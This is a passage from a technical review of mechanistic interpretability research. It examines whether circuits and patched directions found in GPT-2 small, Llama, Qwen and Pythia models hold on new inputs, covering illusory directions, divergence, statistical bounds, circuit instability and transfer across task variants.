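- DoubleIO prompts name Mary twice: the words "Mary was happy" come before John gives away the drink.
- TripleIO prompts name her three times, with "Mary sat on a bench" as a further sentence.

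The three-step rule fails on both, because dropping every repeated name leaves no name to output. GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", about eight times higher on DoubleIO prompts. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind. The last column is for circuits that Nainani and colleagues found on the new prompts.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
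|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. On TripleIO prompts, its logit difference is about 2.6 times the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit in isolation:

1. In the original sentences, only John's name repeats. The heads that detect repetition get their useful information from the second "John". Paths to those heads from other tokens had little effect, so the search left them out of the circuit.
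2. In a DoubleIO prompt, Mary's name repeats too. In the full model, the repetition signals now concern both names. One of the S-inhibition heads, 8.6, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", which weakens the preference for Mary.
3. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replace everything outside it with averages. This cuts the paths from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition.
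4. John's repetition is now the only one that those heads can detect. Head 8.6 attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary".
5. The name mover heads therefore turn away from John and copy "Mary", which is the right answer.

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject. Like $r$ in the toy network, the paths from the second "Mary" carry nothing useful on the original prompts but matter a great deal on the new ones. Removing them makes the circuit better at the task, so a researcher who checked only its accuracy would conclude that the explanation held. They would have to compare the circuit with the full model to see the failure.

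To find out how the model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the paths missing from the circuit. On DoubleIO prompts, adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model. On TripleIO prompts, the closest match required those 10 and another 10 from the third "Mary". Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and restoring paths from other tokens made the match worse. A new search with path patching found no important new heads.

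The new circuits contain all 26 heads of the original circuit. The original's 110 connections make up 92% of the 120 in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the 130 in the TripleIO circuit. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, most of which keep their roles, but too generous as a claim about which paths matter. The few connections missing from the original circuit were enough to make it a poor account of the model's behaviour, so a high overlap between two circuits doesn't mean that one can replace the other.

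The new circuits are also incomplete, with logit differences a fifth to a quarter lower than the model's. The three-step rule also doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The order of the names seems to affect this choice, since the model does better when Mary comes first and head 2.2 attends more to whichever name appeared first.

### When the test switches on a silent path

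Patching can also make the opposite mistake and credit a path that the model doesn't use. This can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of a component's numbers, and many researchers think networks store information in this form. If $h$ is the component's state on the reference input, $h'$ its state on the counterfactual input and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched state is

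$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

This replaces only the state's component along $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $v$ by adjusting it until patching changes the model's output in the desired way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

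$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input, but it is disconnected, so the output does not depend on it. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third unit hasn't changed, but the output is the same as if it had been patched. The inputs differ in the disconnected first unit, and the patch activates the dormant second unit by transferring part of that difference to it. Replacing the first two units with their values from the input 5 instead gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1.

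Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant relative to a dataset if patching in values from that dataset has almost no effect, but patching in some other value would have a large one. They also describe the illusion equivalently as two signals whose effects normally cancel. Patching along only one of them stops the effects from cancelling, much as patching only $s$ does in the earlier toy network.

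Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads send information to the name movers, including which of the two names came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying the name order in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the logit difference the model lost when they patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A loss above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

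| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. Most of the direction's effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed its "disconnected" part, which can't influence the MLP's output. The residual stream's direction passed the same check, though "disconnected" there means only that the part doesn't affect the three main name movers. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that such directions probably exist in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but writes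 only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

### The reply: is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how networks represent information.

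Their main objection is that Makelov and colleagues' test also rejects correct directions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves only 20% of the direction's effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, and the test would classify the direction as an illusion.

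Wu and colleagues also question how much DAS had found in the MLP. Patching the direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage while the model's behaviour barely changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it halves the logit difference, even if that patch alone can't change the answer.

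In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction to swap one fact for another, such as one landmark's location for another's. Wu and colleagues raise a different objection here, that a direction fitted to a single pair of facts will probably not work on others. This objection applies less to the name experiment, because there Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and templates.

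Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues agree on much of the evidence but disagree about what makes a direction the real one. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they flipped about 70% of predictions by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP, close to the original results. Makelov and colleagues concede that the choice of direction is arbitrary in the three-unit network, because rotating the axes makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one. In GPT-2 small, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP with other components, so their argument depends on treating attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful units. Someone who rejects that assumption has less reason to call the MLP direction an illusion, but still can't infer from the patch alone that the model normally uses it.

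### Harmless and harmful divergence

No input could produce the state $(3, 2, 1)$ in the three-unit network. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this divergence and shows that it is common. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured divergence in three widely used kinds of intervention on real models, including DAS.

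Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and the intervention adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units that can be positive or zero. The network chooses class A if the units add up to more than zero. Natural inputs of class A produce $(0.25, 0, 0)$ or $(0, 0.5, 0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0, 0, 0)$. A common way to change the network's answer from B to A is to add the average difference between the two classes to the previous layer's state. For one of the B inputs, this produces $(0, 0, 0.5)$. The network now answers A, but only because of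 the third unit, which no natural input activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched state back into the region of natural A states, the answer no longer changed to A.

An intervention can also have a side effect that the tests miss. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and a context signal. The patched network outputs A while the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the patch, the signal would have to reach 1 to produce C. A researcher who tested only contexts with weak signals would miss this side effect. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural states and repeating it in different contexts.

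Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS. The penalty pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same values of the variables under study. In a large language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the interventions less accurate. In a small artificial task, directions learned with the penalty worked better on held-out classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and the researchers had no general way to distinguish them.

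*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training, automates the distinction. It flags patched states that are far from the natural ones, and labels them pernicious if the patch also substantially changes the output. Later evidence suggests that distance is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them.

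Among interventions that had produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen then tested whether distance could identify those that had worked through a planted pathway. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task of choosing "he" or "she", so the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others. The distance measure that *reward-lens* uses scored between 0.32 and 0.82, depending on the model and task. The second criterion in *reward-lens*, effect size, can't help much because every successful intervention has a sizeable effect.

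A test of later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within its range on natural inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range but the combination was unnatural, the score on the three larger models fell to 0.39 to 0.70.

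DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models containing the more detectable kind of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through those pathways. This makes sense because DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired output, whether or not the model normally uses it.

The problem looked much rarer in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, where the figure was about 30% when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. These checks can't detect a hidden pathway that keeps every neuron within its natural range, so the true rates could be higher.

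## How far the comparison with training a model goes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare a low AUE to a low training loss, since neither guarantees a low value on another distribution. The parts correspond as follows:

| Training a model | Explaining a model |
|---|---|
| The fitted model | The hypothesis |
| The training set | The discovery dataset |
| The right answers | The full network's outputs |
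| The loss | The unexplained effect |
| The training algorithm | The search for a circuit |
| A held-out test set | Pairs that played no part in the search |

If the comparison is sound, statistical results about training should apply to explanations too. Statisticians distinguish two reasons why a model may do worse on new inputs. One is sampling error, where the training examples happen to misrepresent the distribution they came from. The other is distribution shift, where the new inputs come from a different distribution. Adding more examples from the old distribution reduces only sampling error.

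### Sampling error

Nobody can compute an AUE over a whole distribution of text, so researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs. If the unexplained effect always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate can be. For $n$ independent pairs and one hypothesis fixed in advance, the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the true AUE with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this comes to ±0.043.

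The guarantee is weaker if the researcher tried many hypotheses and kept the best, because the best score may be partly luck. Covering $K$ candidates means replacing $2/\alpha$ with $2K/\alpha$. A million candidates widen the margin to ±0.094, which is still usable. But GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and a search that could return any subset of them has $2^{32491}$ candidates. That widens the margin to ±3.4, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Allowing only circuits with exactly 100 connections reduces it to ±0.58. Regularisation helps in training for much the same reason, since it leaves fewer solutions that could fit by chance.

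A held-out set avoids this problem. If the researcher picks a circuit on one sample and then scores it once on 1,000 fresh pairs, the margin is ±0.043 however many candidates the search considered. This works only if the researcher has not used those pairs to form or revise the hypothesis, even if the network never trained on them. In the induction experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used texts that the model had not trained on, but they revised their hypothesis after seeing how it scored on those texts. Reusing the texts matters little with 100,000 texts and three revisions, but it could matter a lot in an automatic search on a few hundred prompts.

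These margins also hold only if the unexplained effect has an upper limit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend the average KL divergence, which avoids cancellation but has no upper limit. If the network gives a token a probability of 50% and the patched network gives it almost none, the divergence can be arbitrarily large, and a single such pair can dominate the average. The change in loss, which they used for induction, has the same problem. A researcher who wants a guarantee can cap the measure or count how often the top-ranked token changes.

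### Two bounds for a shift

Let $P$ be the distribution of pairs in the discovery data and $Q$ the distribution of new pairs, and suppose the unexplained effect never exceeds $M$. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of pairs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

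$$\mathrm{AUE}_Q \le \mathrm{AUE}_P + M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If no pair is more than $C$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, there is also a density-ratio bound:

$$\mathrm{AUE}_Q \le C \cdot \mathrm{AUE}_P.$$

Suppose $M = 1$ and a hypothesis has an AUE of 0.02 on discovery data that is 90% statements and 10% questions. The new data is 70% statements and 30% questions, but the statements and questions are drawn from the same distributions as before. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the first formula gives an upper bound of 0.22. Questions are three times as likely in the new data, so $C = 3$ and the density-ratio bound is 0.06.

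Neither bound helps with inputs of a kind that the discovery data never contained. In the density-ratio bound, $C$ becomes infinite. The total variation bound stays finite, but only because it allows the maximum error on every unseen pair. For example, the toy network $y = u + 4r + (s - t)$ had an AUE of 0 when $r$ was always 0. When $r = 1$ on 10% of inputs, 19% of pairs include at least one such input. The unexplained effect is at most 4, so the bound is $4 \times 0.19 = 0.76$, close to the true value of 0.72. With the same limit of 4, the bound would also be 0.76 if the output did not depend on $r$.

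If all the new inputs are of an unseen kind, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is $\mathrm{AUE}_P + M$, which any hypothesis satisfies. For a circuit found on 15 templates and applied to news stories, the distance is close to 1, because the templates' sentences almost never occur in the news.

The comparison holds up well here because the same mathematics applies to both columns of the table, and in neither case does it cover inputs unlike those in the data.

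### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Training the same architecture on a different sample usually produces different weights. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much a circuit changes when it is found using a different sample. They start from the effect of patching one connection on one pair of inputs. A connection's importance is the average of this effect over the whole distribution of input pairs, and researchers have to estimate that average from a finite dataset. A selection rule, such as a cut-off, then turns the estimates into a circuit.

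Instability can enter at each stage. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Computing exact effects for every connection is slow, so researchers commonly use edge attribution patching, which estimates them from gradients (how fast the output changes as an internal value changes). The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean. The selection rule can then amplify small differences, because a slight change in the effect of a connection near the cut-off can move it into or out of the circuit.

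Méloux and colleagues tested three models on the name task, on subject–verb agreement and on a "greater-than" task. In the last of these, the model has to continue a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They varied the data in three ways and searched for a circuit each time:

- They drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping.
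- They made fresh datasets, mostly with the program that had generated the original prompts.
- They paraphrased the prompts.

They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the average overlap for the model and task combinations they tested in all three ways.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrases |
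|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. Of the eight model and task combinations they bootstrapped, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes, and it produced the same circuit every time.

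Oddly, bootstrapping changed the circuits more than fresh data or paraphrases did. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. But fresh datasets contain sampling noise too, so they should vary about as much as bootstrapped datasets of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 66% of inputs under bootstrapping but on only 15% with fresh data, which also suggests that the datasets differed in some other way. The table is therefore good evidence that circuits are unstable, but poor evidence that a change of distribution affects them less than sampling noise does. The changes of distribution were also mild, since every prompt still posed the same task in much the same form.

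The search settings also mattered. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven versions of the method. Six of the resulting circuits gave a different answer from the model on 19% or 20% of inputs, so by that measure they were equally good. Yet their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, and they had between 10 and 28 connections. In GPT-2 small, they varied all the settings together and collected 330 circuits for the same task. Together, these used 464 different connections, only 7 of which appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

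Variation between runs matters more for an explanation than for a trained model. Most users won't care if two training runs give different weights but the same predictions. But a circuit is a claim about which parts of the network perform a task, so two different circuits are two different claims, even if they are equally faithful. The overlap figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because they count every connection equally, so a stable core could be hidden among minor connections that vary, and because circuits with different connections can sometimes do the same job. The study also covers only one family of search methods, although Méloux and colleagues expect similar problems wherever a method averages variable scores and then applies a cut-off. Researchers can also use resampling to identify the connections that recur.

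### Several circuits that fit equally well

More data would reduce some of this instability, but it could not single out one circuit if several matched the network equally well on the entire distribution. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable.

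Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network is small enough that they could run every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network removed, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

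They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps under patching. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all. When they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

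The ambiguity also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The researchers could not list all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 that worked in its last few layers alone.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so a wider dataset could not have settled which circuit was right. A perfect score shows that a circuit can do the task alone, but the intact network may not rely on it. Comparing the effects of interventions might rule out some circuits, although the 159 matches had already passed a test of that kind.

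Two circuits that match a language model on every sentence in the discovery dataset may give different answers on other sentences. The inductive bias of the search then determines which circuit is found and therefore the prediction for those sentences, just as the inductive bias of training determined the star-and-moon classifier's predictions.

### Testing a circuit that someone has already found

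Instead of searching again, a researcher can take a published circuit and ask whether the data contradict it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the full model.
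- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. To find out how much a useless connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing parts of them.

The minimality test examines many connections, so some could look useless by chance. Shi and colleagues allow for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of connections tested. The same correction widened ±0.043 to ±0.094 for a million candidates.

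They tested six circuits. The two from compiled transformers, whose circuits are known, passed all three tests. A circuit for induction passed independence and minimality, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The circuits for the name and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small failed all three. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

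Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The name and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. So the published circuits did reflect something real about the model, even though they fell short of the ideal.

A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data don't provide enough evidence to reject it, so a pass on a small sample is weak evidence for the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. They also kept each circuit's original experimental set-up, so their results address sampling error but not a change of distribution.

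### Where the comparison breaks down

A researcher can test an explanation on any new text without knowing the correct output, which measuring the model's loss would require. The test only compares the outputs of the full network and the patched one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using this to monitor a model after release. If a hypothesis that explained a behaviour throughout training stops explaining it, the model may now be producing the same outputs for a different reason, and developers could investigate before anything visibly goes wrong.

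The method can detect a failure only once the researcher has the new inputs, so it can't rule one out in advance. Path patching also needs a counterfactual for every reference input. Swapping one name for another is easy in a template, but a page of a novel may have no obvious equivalent swap.

A second difference is that the network and its explanation can fail separately. On the prompts that name Mary two or three times, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on average, but the original circuit no longer matched it. Conversely, the star-and-moon classifier made mistakes when the shapes moved, but the explanation that it goes by location would have predicted them. A model's accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show whether an explanation of it still holds. An explanation that correctly predicts failures may be the more valuable kind.

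Researchers can also read a network's weights, which provide evidence that a training set can't. Suppose that in the two-layer network, $f_1$ multiplies its input by a matrix that sends every possible output of $f_0$ to zero. The path through both layers is then unimportant for every input, and researchers can show this without a dataset. Proving it by patching alone would require testing every possible input, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge, and they see patching as a complement to this kind of detailed analysis. Real language models rarely offer such clean cases. Still, the comparison with training doesn't rule out conclusions about untested inputs, provided they rest on something besides the data.

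### Assumptions that carry a result to new inputs

Learning theory gives a more precise reason why test results need help from assumptions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study explanations of single predictions, such as the gradient of a model's output at one input. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of functions that the model could be than the prediction alone does. (Their measure of complexity reflects how well a set of functions can fit random labels.)

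If a model is known only to be differentiable, its gradient at a point gives the slope there but doesn't show how the model behaves nearby, because the function can bend sharply close to that point. The gradient becomes informative if the model is also known to have small slopes and little curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. The theorems don't cover circuits, which draw on many inputs and on the network's internals. Circuits face a similar difficulty, though, because results on tested inputs constrain behaviour on untested ones only if something limits how differently the network can behave on them.

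In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. Their framework comes from causal inference, where a result is transportable if applying it in a new setting can be justified, given the known differences between the two settings. A patching experiment measures the average effect of an intervention over the tested prompts. Applying the result elsewhere requires a further assumption about what stays the same.

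The example of statements and questions shows how much a premise can add. Suppose the AUE is 0.01 on statements and 0.11 on questions, which averages to 0.02 in the discovery data. Assume that these two values stay the same and only the proportions change. If $z$ stands for the kind of pair, then

$$\mathrm{AUE}_Q = \sum_z Q(z)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\delta \mid z] = 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.11 = 0.04.$$

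The bounds gave only upper limits, 0.06 and 0.22. With the assumption, the researcher can make a prediction, and knows to distrust it if the new data contain commands or a different sort of question. Similarly, someone who had limited their claim about the name circuit to sentences in which exactly one name repeats would have known in advance that the circuit might fail when Mary's name repeats too.

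Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A common pattern was generalising a finding from a single distribution. They don't conclude that the findings are wrong, and they note that using verbs such as "encodes" may just be a habit in the field.

Joshi and colleagues contrast their position with a pragmatic view they attribute to a 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues. On that view, researchers should test a method on tasks where success would mean progress towards their real goal, and judge it by the results. Whether the method has recovered the network's true mechanism matters less. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail on the real goal. They give the example of model edits that stop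 working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

The disagreement matters most when the eventual inputs are unknown. The pragmatic approach works well if researchers can sample the inputs they care about, because they can then measure the explanation's error on those inputs, with only sampling error remaining. Otherwise, they have to assume that the test resembles the real task, and stating that assumption at least lets others check it. But Joshi and colleagues have not yet shown that their framework predicts failures in practice. They list as an open question whether researchers can use transportability criteria to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.

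## Whether circuits hold on new inputs

The name circuit in GPT-2 small stopped matching the model on prompts that repeated Mary's name. One case can't show how common such failures are, so researchers have begun to test many circuits across many datasets. They usually find a circuit on dataset A, run it on dataset B, and compare its faithfulness there with that of a circuit found on B. They need the second circuit for comparison because the model's behavior is harder to explain on some datasets than on others.

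### 136 pairs of task variants

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) applied this design to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four tasks: the name task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model then completes a sentence about one of the boxes. For example, if the medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, the model should continue "Box D contains the" with "medicine".

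They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Two variants in a pair differ in one respect, such as the number of people or boxes, the wording, or the use of letters instead of names. For each variant, they ran a form of edge attribution patching on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's connections. They then scored the circuit on 200 other prompts with

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

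Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with counterfactual values everywhere. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

A borrowed circuit will often score slightly below a variant's own circuit by chance, so Rai and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how much each score varies between samples, typically about 6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded this variation.

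| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

With each direction of a pair counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. This total is a poor guide to circuits in general, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding and results differ widely between tasks. It also counts narrow failures the same as complete ones.

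Some circuits were much less faithful on new inputs. Rai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a set of entity-binding prompts that list eight boxes and then ask about one of them. The circuit they found for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Most people would call this the same task, since only the letter of the box in the question changes. Circuits transferred less well when the box they were tested on was further from the box they were found on.

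Other variants change the prompt's meaning as well as its wording. In "John was given drink by", the right answer is still Mary, but she is now the giver, so it would be less surprising if the model handled this prompt differently.

When transfer works in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other needs and something extra, so that its circuit covers both. Or the two variants may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. But a one-way failure matters just as much to someone relying on a published circuit if it is in the direction they need.

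### How one circuit can hide two mechanisms

A researcher could try to avoid these failures by searching for a circuit on a mixture of prompt variants. Rai and colleagues show that this can produce a faithful circuit that is harder to interpret. The search ranks connections by their average effect, and a connection that matters greatly on only half the prompts can still have a high average. The circuit therefore includes connections from both mechanisms, though only some of them matter for any given prompt.

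To demonstrate this, they mixed whole tasks. The table shows the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, yet the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. You couldn't tell from its faithfulness scores that it combines two mechanisms. Mixed circuits don't always do well on both tasks. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

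Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits:

1. For each prompt, record the smallest set of connections that carries 99% of the estimated effect.
2. Compress these records and put prompts with similar ones in the same group.
3. Find a separate circuit for each group.

When the data mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, and in four of those pairs the new circuits clearly divided along the same line. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in only two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping did not consistently reveal more structure than random splits did. Rai and colleagues set the number of groups in these tests, rather than leaving the method to determine it.

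Grouping prompts can limit a hypothesis to those it fits. But Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, and without a way to do that, a researcher can't tell which circuit should apply to it.

### Different connections that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying a sequence differ depending on how common the tokens are, and then tested whether the differences matter. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and added a control condition that draws on all of them. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three datasets per condition.

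In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), pairs of circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for pairs from the same band. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search on fresh data, and the frequency band added little.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether connections found in only one condition were specialised for it. They started with the connections shared by all five conditions, added those unique to one, and measured accuracy on every condition. Specialised connections should help mainly on the condition they came from. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition that supplied the connections.

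The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, compared with 71% in the smallest. Adding the connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters, so the connections unique to one condition could add almost nothing more.

In another test, which did not use the circuits, the researchers patched the residual stream from the end of one prompt into a second prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

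Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits kept more connections. This explanation is compatible with a single copying mechanism, but a circuit found on common words can still leave out connections that rare words need.

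The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" to match the subject. The connections unique to one band gave 94% to 99% as much benefit on other bands as on their own. The advantage of rare-word circuits did not recur, so it seems specific to the copying task.

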